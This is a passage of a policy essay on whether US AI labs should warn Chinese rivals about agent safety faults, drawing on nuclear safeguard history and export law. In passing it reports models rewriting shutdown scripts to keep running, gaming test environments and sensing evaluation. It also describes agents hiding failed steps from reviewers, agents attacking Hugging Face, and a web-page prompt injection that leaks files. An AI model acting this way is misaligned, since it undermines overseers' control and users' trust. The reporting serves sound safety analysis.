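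The State Department approved a programme but limited it to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material, and officials from six government bodies supervised it. The two sides did some useful work within those limits, including a week-long demonstration of equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material, held in Beijing in June 1998. But Hecker says the Americans lost the close ties they had built with China's weapons scientists.

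Weak ties may have made it difficult to share complex safeguards, as Ding argues, but the ties were weak partly because Washington was reluctant to share. Hecker describes Chinese hosts who gave American visitors extraordinary access to weapons sites and were eager to do more.

These contacts also did not mean that the two sides trusted each other. Five Americans visited Lop Nur in June 1990, and three of them had links to intelligence analysis, which Hecker says the Chinese knew. One of the three was Danny Stillman of Los Alamos. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he travelled to China nine times during the 1990s, six of them after he retired, and that the CIA later blocked parts of his book about what he saw. American officials had reason to suspect that Chinese visitors to the United States were doing something similar.

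### The Cox report

In 1998 a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by the Republican Christopher Cox, began investigating whether American satellite companies had given China sensitive rocket technology. That October it widened the inquiry to include spying at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Its report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads.

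The public version of the Cox report came out in late May 1999. Days later, China's cabinet invited television crews to watch a man download technical details of American warheads from an American website (Laris, 1999, *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data*). China also cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories for several years. In the United States, the report led to polygraph tests, limits on foreign visitors and a climate of suspicion towards Asian Americans, according to FAS (2001). By 2001 Cox himself was complaining that "senseless and often offensive" security measures undermined support for real ones.

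The report was partly right. A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, and that this had probably sped up some of its work. The panel thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own designs than to copy American warheads. It also recommended a separate study of scientific contacts, because they might help keep weapons safe and under control. Hecker says Washington ignored this advice, and that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos. He directed the laboratory for much of the period in question, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the panel's findings support much of his account.

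When American officials tried to restart the exchanges in 2003, a Chinese general, Qian Shaojun, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration was willing to call it legal but not beneficial, and the weapons laboratories never resumed their programme. Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes did recover for a time, but NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says competition between the two countries has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still meet, most recently outside Beijing in July 2026.

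China may have obtained safeguards despite American refusals to share them. Hecker and his colleagues suspected in 1994 that Russia had already helped with PALs. China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosives in July 1996, in the last of a series of nuclear tests. If these accounts are right, the United States at most delayed the improvements. It also lost some insight into China's weapons programme, while Chinese scientists continued to work with Russian ones. Hecker believes they focused mainly on the science behind nuclear weapons and paid much less attention to safety and security.

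### Pakistan and the kill switch

American officials debated helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons at least twice, after it tested them in 1998 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) reproduces a *New York Times* account of the debate. Many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to offer permissive action links (PALs), which guard against unauthorized use, because they thought Pakistan's weapons were among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere replied that the transfer would be illegal. Some also feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons, a concern that had already been an argument against sharing with China.

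RAND describes another fear, that Pakistan would keep its weapons closer to readiness if it had better control over them. The officials judged that this response, a form of risk compensation, could make the world more dangerous.

Pakistan had doubts too. According to the *Times*, Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons. The suspicion was reasonable, because a PAL is designed to stop a weapon from working, and Pakistani engineers could not easily have proved that an American-made one responded only to their own codes. To reassure them, the Americans might have had to reveal details of the device that they wanted to keep secret.

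The United States gave simpler help instead. Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007) puts the cost at almost $100 million over the six years to November 2007, so the spending continued after the period Ding covers. The NZ Herald reports that the money paid for Pakistanis to train in the United States and for a training centre in Pakistan, which was then far from ready. A former official from the programme said that "you are never sure what you really accomplished". Pakistan would not reveal important details about its arsenal, so the Americans couldn't check what the help had achieved.

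Secrecy protected the programme from the kind of politics that ended the exchanges with China. *NY Times Says It Held Back Story on Pakistan-US Nuclear Security Program*, a notice from the American press-freedom group RCFP, says the newspaper learned about the programme in 2004 and delayed its story for three years at the White House's request. The delay also kept the public from asking during those years whether the spending was effective.

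### Why Russia received more

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving Russia with a huge nuclear arsenal and little money to look after it. Hecker first visited Russia's two main weapons institutes in 1992. He and his colleagues began with joint scientific research, which he considers the best way to build trust, and moved on to more sensitive subjects.

In December 1994 the United States and Russia signed an agreement creating the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, in which weapons scientists from both countries discussed how to prevent accidents, theft and unauthorised use. Although relations were good, the two sides agreed on security rules in advance and tried to keep to ideas as far as they could, generally exchanging procedures and abstract techniques instead of the designs of particular weapons.

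Russia differed from China in other ways that could explain the outcome. Its economic crisis made theft or loss of control an urgent danger. Hecker expected similar turmoil in China's weapons programme but didn't find it. Russia also had less to learn from the United States. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and only about 45 by China, so a Russian scientist would have learned much less than a Chinese one from a careless remark about warhead design.

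### How strong is the comparison?

Ding's evidence comes from archives and 20 interviews. The United States is the potential supplier in all of his cases, so differences between supplying governments can't account for the results. He also includes two refusals, which helps because a study of successful transfers alone could easily have credited the Russian exchanges to a factor that was also present in China.

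Pakistan is a particularly useful case because Washington gave it one kind of help and refused it another over the same years. General hostility or friendship between the countries can't explain that difference. The law might, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty treats Pakistan, which first tested in 1998, as a state without nuclear weapons. But legal concerns are a less convincing explanation for China, and Washington withheld the complex devices from China too.

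The study covers just four cases, and only the Soviet one involves sharing an idea alone. Interviewees may misremember what they thought decades earlier or defend decisions they made, and governments keep many of the relevant documents secret. The study explains when the United States shared safeguards, but not whether sharing them made anyone safer.

The effect of a safeguard's complexity is also hard to separate from the effect of its closeness to the weapon. The equipment that Americans demonstrated in Beijing in 1998 was complex and needed experts on site, yet Washington approved it when trust was low. It protected nuclear material in storage and revealed little about how to build a warhead, whereas a complex lock inside a warhead could reveal much more. Officials may therefore have cared more about what a rival could learn from a safeguard than about how complex it was.

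None of the four decisions shows that the United States owed anyone its help. American officials were mainly trying to protect Americans. But the United States did make an enemy's most dangerous technology safer at the height of the Cold War, which weakens one argument for withholding safety warnings, that no serious government would do this.

### Can developers separate an AI safeguard from the AI?

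Early permissive action links (PALs) were locks that an engineer could understand without understanding the bomb, and adding one didn't make the explosion any bigger. Later versions were built deep into the warhead's electronics, which made them harder to bypass but also harder to explain without describing the warhead.

AI safeguards vary in the same way. A monitor that reads an agent's actions and alerts a human is something like an early lock, since a developer can add it without retraining the model. Training methods such as RLHF are more like later locks, or even riskier to share, because they change the model itself and often make it more useful.

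In the hidden-failure case, the two-sentence warning reveals even less than McNaughton's speech did, because it describes a danger but no remedy. The fix is harder to classify, because showing the AI reviewer an independent log is as simple an idea as a coded lock, but the company would have to build it into its training.

That last step may need some tacit knowledge. If the reviewer takes off one mark for each failure an agent leaves out of its account, the agent might go on hiding failures, because a clean-looking account still earns more than one mark. If the reviewer takes off fifty, the agent may bury the important failures under hundreds of harmless ones, such as a web page that took two tries to load. The American engineers would have found a workable penalty through trial and error. They could write it down, but it might not suit an agent the Chinese company had trained on different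 tasks.

The company could run its own trials, which would take time, or the laboratory could let its own engineers help, which is riskier. Hecker thinks Chinese nuclear scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular secrets, because good research habits outlast facts about a weapon, which soon go out of date. Engineers who spent a month solving a problem together would learn a lot about how the other company chooses experiments and organises its work. The laboratory should start with the written fix, which gives away much less.

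The knowledge gap between the two sides is also smaller in AI than it was between American and Chinese nuclear scientists in 1994. As with Russia, a recipient that already knows most of what the sender does has less to gain from an accidental disclosure, though even a lead of a few months can matter.

### Companies in place of governments

Agnew ran a company when he brought China's request back to the United States, but he could not grant it because the government controlled the technology and classified the details. An AI company owns its safety findings and can send a warning the same day, unless the law forbids it.

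Chinese nuclear scientists sometimes preferred to deal with people who did not represent a government. In 1994 Yang Fujia, the physicist who arranged many of the visits, told Hecker that he could work directly with the weapons academy if he came as a scientist, but had to go through a military commission in Beijing if he came as an official. Yang advised "no mixing", according to the same account. Private contacts also survived the Cox report. John Lewis, a professor at Stanford University, kept his links with China's nuclear organisations, and after Hecker joined Stanford in 2005 he could again work with many of the same Chinese scientists.

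In a 2020 review that Hecker cites, Brad Roberts of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory concluded that semi-official nuclear talks with China had improved understanding but had not led to lasting changes in policy. Unlike Stanford and the Chinese weapons laboratories, AI companies also compete with one another for customers. A manager at a Chinese AI company therefore has more reason to distrust a message from a competitor than Hu Side, who had run the weapons academy, had to distrust a professor.

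The satellite affair that led to the Cox report may be a better guide for companies than the history of PALs. In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite made by the American company Loral. Loral, which had an interest in the next launch succeeding, took part in a review of the failure. Helping to make a rocket more reliable can also help make missiles more reliable, even if it looks like ordinary safety work. Hecker reports the later claim that China had gained a "significant benefit" from Loral's help. Loral paid a $14 million fine in 2002, and another satellite company, Hughes, was fined $32 million.

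An AI company could cause a similar problem by sending a Chinese company a detailed analysis of why the Chinese model kept failing at long tasks, even if it called the analysis a safety report. The two-sentence warning is much less likely to cause that problem, because it tells the Chinese company that its agents have a fault and leaves the analysis to its engineers.

Companies are also poorly equipped to manage long technical exchanges. The American and Russian governments could set rules for their scientists, use intelligence agencies to look for abuses and threaten to end the programme. A single company can do some of this but will struggle to judge the military value of what its engineers might reveal. Companies can reasonably send short messages in place of governments, but they would probably need government help with anything like the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange.

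Governments may find that hard to arrange. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research organisation, argues that engagement between the United States and China could make both countries' AI systems safer and let each side see which precautions the other takes. But ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, warns that Beijing may see ambitious proposals for AI deals as a covert attempt to contain its rise, and that it is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control requires. A warning avoids this difficulty because the recipient doesn't have to give anything in return.

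### What copying changes

A country has to build a separate lock for each warhead, but a developer can install a software safeguard in a million copies of an agent almost as easily as in one. If the American laboratory sends the Chinese company a working fix, every business that downloads the model could benefit, and the company could pass the fix on to other developers the same day.

Had the United States given Pakistan a few hundred locks, China would have had to learn to manufacture them before putting copies in its own weapons. But anybody who obtains a piece of software can run it without understanding it. A laboratory that shares software therefore loses control of it quickly, and should assume that whatever it sends to one rival will reach all of them. That is helpful when a safeguard only protects people, but dangerous when it also makes an agent much more capable.

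The fear of a kill switch also takes a different form with AI. The code that compares an agent's account with a log would be short enough for engineers to read line by line, but they can't read the billions of weights in a trained AI model this way. If the fix came with the laboratory's own AI reviewer, the Chinese company might reasonably worry that the reviewer had been designed to ignore certain failures. The laboratory can avoid this problem as McNaughton did, by describing the idea and letting the other side build it.

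A written message also provides a record of what was shared. General Qian wanted Washington to confirm that the earlier cooperation had been legal and useful because both sides had spent years under suspicion over what they had shared. If a congressional committee asks in 2030 what an American laboratory told a Chinese competitor, the laboratory will be in a much better position if it can produce the exact two sentences it sent.

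## Do concerns about the Chinese state outweigh a duty to its developers?

A congressional committee that read those two sentences would probably ask why an American company was helping a Chinese one. Chinese companies answer to a government that censors its citizens and competes with the United States for military power. Even a laboratory that cares about the clerk in Chengdu has to consider whether a warning would also strengthen that government. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have made one of the fullest cases for keeping China behind in AI, and both also support talks with China about AI safety.

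### The case for an American lead

Dictatorships have always needed large numbers of people to watch, censor and arrest others, which has limited how repressive they could be. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (14 May 2026) argues that powerful AI could remove this limit. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control ethnic minorities, and better models would make such surveillance cheaper and more thorough. Anthropic adds that China's exports of this technology have helped autocrats in other countries.

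In the paper, Anthropic also says that the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could put a new model's abilities to military use within weeks. The paper's most concrete example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own and combine them into an attack. Anthropic released it to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before American defenders had anything similar.

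Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the gaps in its controls on advanced chips and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. Without such a lead, the company expects laboratories in both countries to release models faster and with less testing, and governments to avoid regulation for fear of falling behind.

Amodei's September essay, which proposes slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up, gives another reason to want a lead. As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because slowing more could let Chinese projects overtake them. Amodei expects those projects to run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". He thinks that if those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies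 militarily.

The loss of lead time is the strongest part of the case against sharing, because people outside the United States also benefit if the leading companies have time to be careful. If Chinese developers are 90 days behind and a shared technique saves them 30 days, American companies lose a third of the time they could have spent on safety.

Anthropic and Amodei both want to keep talking to Chinese experts. Anthropic supports dialogue on safety "when possible" and says everyone has an interest in safe AI, wherever it comes from. It expects the talks to go best if the United States is far ahead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar claim the day the paper came out, saying that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The third step of Amodei's September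 plan is global coordination, including with authoritarian governments where possible. In November, he restated it as working with China on safety while keeping the export controls, and welcomed the two governments' plan for an incident hotline. He also wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

The paper ends with three recommendations, on chips, access to American models and exports of American AI, and none is for laboratories to keep quiet about dangerous faults. If anything, Amodei's prediction that Chinese projects will take risks that American companies avoid is a reason to tell those projects about the risks.

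It also does not follow that a laboratory should save its warnings until the lead is larger. The Chinese company in the hidden-failure case will publish its model in six weeks, long before 2028. A larger lead would make later warnings more useful, though, because American laboratories would encounter new failures a year or two before Chinese ones.

### How careful are Chinese developers?

Anthropic accepts that more researchers in China now worry about AI safety, but says Chinese companies' safety practices lag behind those of American companies. It cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Anthropic also says that, as of 2025, only three of the 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety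 test results, and none had published results on whether its models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, later reviewed 857 individual models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the companies had published safety results for 31 of these models, and for only nine by the day of release. Those figures probably make current practice look worse than it is, since a minor model from 2021 counts as much as the best one from 2026. Companies may also run tests and keep the results private.

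R1-0528 dates from May 2025, and DeepSeek has since released several models. Concordia AI evaluated a more recent one in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the evaluation but had no say in the tests or the findings. Concordia AI concluded that the model was substantially safer than the April version and, with additional guardrails, at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study.

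The model was much weaker when testers adapted their jailbreaks to its defences, and its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without guardrails. In tests without them, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.

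The same evaluation found that the model sometimes searched for the answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problems. OpenAI's agents did this on a far larger scale before they attacked Hugging Face, so DeepSeek could probably use what OpenAI learned.

Chinese institutions have also found problems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a major think tank under the industry ministry, found insufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks in most of the coding models it tested. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that the academy anonymises most of its results, so a foreign laboratory can't use them to work out which company needs a warning.

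Chinese practice shows signs of changing. In June 2026 China's cabinet called for better rules on testing and certification, which Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interprets as preparation for controls on model releases. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that ByteDance has set up a safety department and that Moonshot has restricted Kimi's use for hacking. The director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who chairs the national working group on AI safety standards, wants countries to recognise one another's evaluations (*AI Safety in China #26*).

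Some developers outside China also have poor safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and the American company xAI. A laboratory that refused to warn companies with poor safety records would have to withhold warnings from xAI too.

### Does carelessness weaken the case for a warning?

A company that rarely tests its models may ignore a warning, but it is also less likely to find the fault without one. A warning prevents a faulty release only if the company would otherwise have missed the fault and then acts on what it hears. The chance of this is

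(1 − chance of finding the fault alone) × chance of acting on the warning.

The table uses invented numbers, and assumes that a company which finds the fault by itself will fix it.

| Company | Finds the fault alone | Acts on a warning | Warning prevents a faulty release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 90% | 18% |
| Careless | 10% | 30% | 27% |
| Reckless | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |

Warning the careless company does more good than warning the careful one, even though the careless company is only a third as likely to act. This would stop being true if its chance of acting fell below 20%. Evidence that Chinese companies test too little therefore strengthens the case for warning them, unless it also shows that they ignore what they learn. DeepSeek's decision to pay for an independent evaluation suggests that it, at least, wants to know about problems with its models.

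The recipient's carelessness is a better reason to withhold a sensitive technique. The laboratory would have to rely on the recipient to keep the details secret and measure whether the technique worked, and a company with weak security and few tests might do neither.

### The distillation dispute

Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of industrial espionage, saying they created thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

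China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and said the United States was politicising the issue (*Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance*, 2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. The two governments therefore disagree about both how much distillation has happened and whether it is wrong.

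If the accusations are true, an American laboratory has reason to be angry and to block the accounts. It may also refuse to share research that it would exchange with a trustworthy partner. But withholding a warning to punish the company would mostly hurt its customers, such as the clerk in Chengdu, who opened no fraudulent accounts.

A laboratory that believes its models have been copied may even have more reason to send the warning. A model trained on another model's outputs can acquire the other model's behavior. If the Chinese company had trained its agents on reports written by the laboratory's faulty agents, the company's agents could have learned from those reports, as well as from the recipe, to hide failures. The laboratory would not be to blame for what the company took without permission, but it would have better evidence that the company's users were in danger.

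Distillation is also a good reason to keep the internal evidence private, because a company could use thousands of transcripts of an advanced agent at work to train a copy. A two-sentence warning would not contain enough text to distil a model.

### How strong is the evidence that a Chinese lead would be dangerous?

Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", because Amodei doesn't explain which abilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. To turn a higher test score into drones, China would also need minerals, factories, engineers and military units that could use them, and a small lead might disappear with the next American release. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticizes American policy for coming to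 rely on fears that China would gain "unspecified advantages" from reaching advanced AI first.

Bauschard finds a contradiction in Amodei's position too. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China he assumes that AI will obey the Chinese government.

These criticisms are more convincing about drones than about hacking. Hacking doesn't require factories, and an attacker with a few months' exclusive use of a model like Mythos Preview could break into many systems before their owners found the weaknesses. A government might also lose control of some AI systems while using others effectively, so the two dangers Amodei describes can coexist. Still, neither he nor Anthropic shows that a lead of any particular size would let China dominate democracies.

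A large American lead could also be dangerous, because it could look to China like what Bauschard calls "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to matching human intelligence.

Some critics distrust the motives behind the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes American technology companies invoking Chinese competition to avoid regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. That motive fits Amodei poorly, since his November essay proposes testing requirements and speed limits for companies like his own. A competitive motive seems more plausible. Liu Shaoshan, a director at a Shenzhen AI institute, suggested that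 Anthropic wants restrictions because it competes with Chinese open-source models. Anthropic would benefit from weaker competitors, but that doesn't make its argument false.

### Would China believe the warning?

Many Chinese researchers see the danger as coming from American AI companies instead. On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone. He wrote, "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that", and compared Anthropic's permanent control of the best AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, finds the comparison abhorrent but reports that responses from Chinese technologists were overwhelmingly supportive. DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it.

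Chinese officials and state media have been critical too. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the foreign ministry called American proposals for a slowdown "fearmongering" and that state media described a "Cold War playbook". Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the May paper ill-timed and criticized it for advocating tougher measures instead of dialogue. The complaint about timing is understandable, because the paper appeared while American and Chinese officials were meeting in Beijing. But Anthropic did endorse dialogue in the paper, although it gave far more space to keeping China behind.

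If a Chinese laboratory found the hidden-failure fault first, its managers could use Liu's reasoning to justify keeping quiet. They might argue that an American lead would leave a few private companies in control of the world's most powerful technology, so China shouldn't help those companies fix their agents. Anthropic could reply that American voters can replace their government and Chinese citizens can't. That difference is real and may matter a great deal to who should lead, but it gives neither side a reason to withhold a warning and let the other's payroll clerks lose their files.

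Hostility may also make the conflict Amodei fears more likely. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises him for overlooking the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which arms itself in response. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, rules made by democracies alone can't contain them.

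The events of September 2026 count against the strongest version of this criticism. Within three weeks, American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying on a huge scale, Amodei published his essay, and Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Harsh words evidently didn't stop the governments from cooperating. Such words could still do more damage between companies. An engineer who thinks Anthropic wants Chinese AI to fail will probably suspect that a warning from Anthropic is meant to delay a release.

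Zhang writes that a Chinese acquaintance who works in the field was baffled when she explained Amodei's views to him. He found it almost implausible that a chief executive would want export controls simply because he believed in democracy. She says Chinese political analysts tend to look for business interests or a coordinated plot behind what American companies say. A laboratory should therefore expect a Chinese recipient to look for a hidden motive in even a sincere warning.

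Sending the test with the warning would help. The laboratory could also deliver both through an organisation that Chinese developers already trust. Concordia AI would be an obvious candidate, because it has evaluated DeepSeek's models and worked with Zhipu's staff.

### The state, the company and the public

Anthropic directs its argument at the Chinese Communist Party and says it doesn't want to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. The duty to warn depends on a similar distinction, because the laboratory owes the warning to the agents' users rather than to the company that develops them.

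A warning to a Chinese developer could also reach the state, which can demand whatever the company knows. Chinese rules already require companies to report software vulnerabilities to the government. When deciding what to send, a laboratory should assume that officials will read it.

This concern changes little in the hidden-failure case, because the warning gives officials no new means of control. The warning would also barely affect the American lead. If it saved the company a day of investigation, it would close about 1% of a 90-day gap, but retraining the agents might delay the company's release by several weeks. A hundred such warnings a year could save more time in total, but each would also give the company another fault to repair.

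The state might also do some good with the warning. The Chinese government is a censor and a military rival, but it also regulates the company, so it could hold back the release if the managers ignored the fault.

The concern is more serious when attackers can exploit a fault that American systems share. In the earlier example, a sentence on a web page makes an agent send its owner's files to a stranger. Chinese intelligence could use that fault against American businesses before they had installed a fix, so the laboratory would have good reason to get American systems repaired before it warned the Chinese company. If that took two weeks, the company would still have four weeks before its release. National security would justify that delay, but it would not justify withholding the warning after American systems were repaired.

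Military use is a harder case. If the Chinese army uses the company's agents, repairing them may make the army more effective. Some faults, however, endanger both sides. An agent that failed to identify a ship but reported it as a confirmed American warship could start a war. Americans would be safer if that agent reported its failure, just as they were safer if Soviet officers needed a code to launch a missile. But an American company would have no duty to report a fault that only made Chinese drones miss their targets.

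Most faults in general-purpose agents affect soldiers and civilians alike, and the laboratory can't warn one group without warning the other. It would need to compare the military gain from a warning with the harm to everyone else from silence. For agents that hide failed steps, the civilian harm is large and fairly certain, while an army that tested its equipment would probably notice the problem anyway. The balance would be different for a model that the company built for the armed forces and sold to nobody else.

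Sharing a safety finding with a Chinese developer can also harm the Chinese public, since some people use jailbreaks to get around censorship. If such a jailbreak also made a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, protecting people from the virus would matter more. But if it only got around political censorship, blocking it would protect nobody, so the laboratory would owe no one a warning.

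The national-security argument is much stronger when applied to techniques. A method that made agents far more capable would shorten the American lead, and the Chinese government could soon use those agents for surveillance or hacking. If the fix would make agents far more capable, the laboratory could send the warning and the test but withhold the fix. The Chinese company would then have to repair its agents itself or postpone its release.

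## What do laws and government channels let companies tell foreign rivals?

An American laboratory that decides to send the Chinese company a warning and a test must still check whether the law allows it. Export controls limit the technical information that companies can send abroad, and antitrust law limits how closely competitors can work together. Chinese companies face their own limits. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, so a company might hope to leave the warning to them.

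### What American export rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, apply to information as well as goods. They define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using a product, or for tasks such as maintaining and repairing it. Sending technology out of the United States is an export, whether by email or in conversation.

Whether an export needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive items, including know-how for making advanced chips. Most other commercial technology falls into a leftover category called EAR99, and a company can usually send it to China without a licence. Findings about how AI agents fail would probably fall under EAR99, unless they revealed something on the list.

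The rules have been getting stricter, but mostly for hardware, and these changes have little to do with a two-sentence warning about a training recipe. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

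The recipient's identity can matter more than the content. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that the department considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. For most Chinese companies on the list, an exporter needs a licence to send anything the export regulations cover, including EAR99 technology. The department added Zhipu in January 2025, saying that the company's research helped to modernise China's military and that it would normally refuse licence applications. An American laboratory could therefore legally send its test to one Chinese developer without a licence but break the law by sending the same file to another. The list changes often, so a laboratory would have to check it on the day it sends the test.

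A bare warning may not count as technology, because a developer can build or run an agent without knowing that agents hide their failures. A cautious lawyer could reply that an engineer would need to know this to repair one. The argument for requiring a licence gets stronger as a message explains more about how to fix the problem. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so the lawyer may well recommend silence even if a court would probably allow the warning.

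Asking officials first takes time. The regulations give the Commerce Department 30 days to answer a request for an advisory opinion and generally allow 90 days for a licence application. In the hidden-failure case, the opinion would arrive 12 days before the release, and the licence could arrive almost seven weeks after it.

The United States has already made an exception for a similar problem. It put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, when some rural American phone companies still depended on Huawei equipment. Within days, the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that, among other things, let American companies tell Huawei about security vulnerabilities in its products. Most of that licence lapsed in August 2020, but the department kept the part that allowed security research to protect existing networks and equipment. It had evidently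 decided that it should not punish Huawei by leaving Huawei's customers exposed. An exception for dangerous faults in AI models could use much the same wording.

Two narrower exceptions help a little. Controls on technology for hacking tools don't apply when somebody reports a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it, but that exception doesn't override the Entity List. Since 2022, companies have also been able to share some less sensitive technology with listed companies when developing technical standards for publication. Zhipu and an American competitor could use this second exception to work on a common test for hidden failures, but standards bodies rarely finish their work within six weeks.

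### Foreign colleagues and go-betweens

If a company reveals technology to a foreign national inside the United States, US export regulations treat this as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule doesn't apply to people with green cards or to refugees whom the United States has accepted.

An American laboratory can normally discuss the hidden-failure fault with a Chinese engineer on its staff who has a work visa, because EAR99 technology doesn't usually need a licence for China. It might need a licence to show the same engineer details of an advanced chip. A private conversation with a Zhipu employee at a conference in San Francisco is riskier, since it would probably count as telling Zhipu.

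A laboratory that gave the fix to a go-between such as Concordia AI, knowing that Concordia would pass it to Zhipu, would still need a licence, because American technology usually stays under American rules after it leaves the country. Concordia could more safely deliver a warning that contained no technology, or point Zhipu to something already public.

Military systems come under stricter rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These restrict help with weapons as well as information about them, so a laboratory should get advice before telling anyone how to repair an agent built for a drone.

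### Why publishing can be easier than a private message

The export regulations don't cover unclassified technology that somebody has "published", which means making it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. If the laboratory put its fix on its blog, Zhipu's engineers could read it there without anyone needing a licence, but emailing it to them privately before it was published could be a crime.

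This makes more sense as a rule for protecting secrets than as a way to keep the fix from Zhipu, since publication gives it to Zhipu and everyone else. Once anyone can read something, requiring a licence to share it with one reader protects nothing. Making Americans ask permission before they publish would also raise serious problems under the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The information must actually be made public, so a confidential notice to the 120 members of an industry alliance wouldn't qualify. The regulations also treat a draft as published if its author intends to make the paper public and sends it to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers. Relying on this rule to send a draft to a competitor's engineering team would be unwise.

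Publication is a good way to warn about the hidden-failure fault, which needs no attacker. It is a poor way to warn about faults that attackers can exploit, such as the earlier web-page flaw, which makes an agent leak its owner's files. Describing that flaw privately to a listed company might be illegal, while explaining it in a blog post that criminals could read would probably be legal, so American law would favour the more dangerous choice. The laboratory would do better to say publicly only that the agent has a serious weakness, apply for a licence to send the details, and ask officials to treat the application as urgent.

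The US government usually can't stop publication by classifying a finding, because Executive Order 13526, the presidential order on classification, applies only to information that the government owns, commissions or controls. A laboratory would have less freedom to publish a fault it found while working on a defence contract, or during a joint test with an agency, than one it found in its own agents.

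### The antitrust worry

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A one-way warning isn't an agreement, and it contains no pricing information. The legal danger grows when competitors agree on how to respond to the warning.

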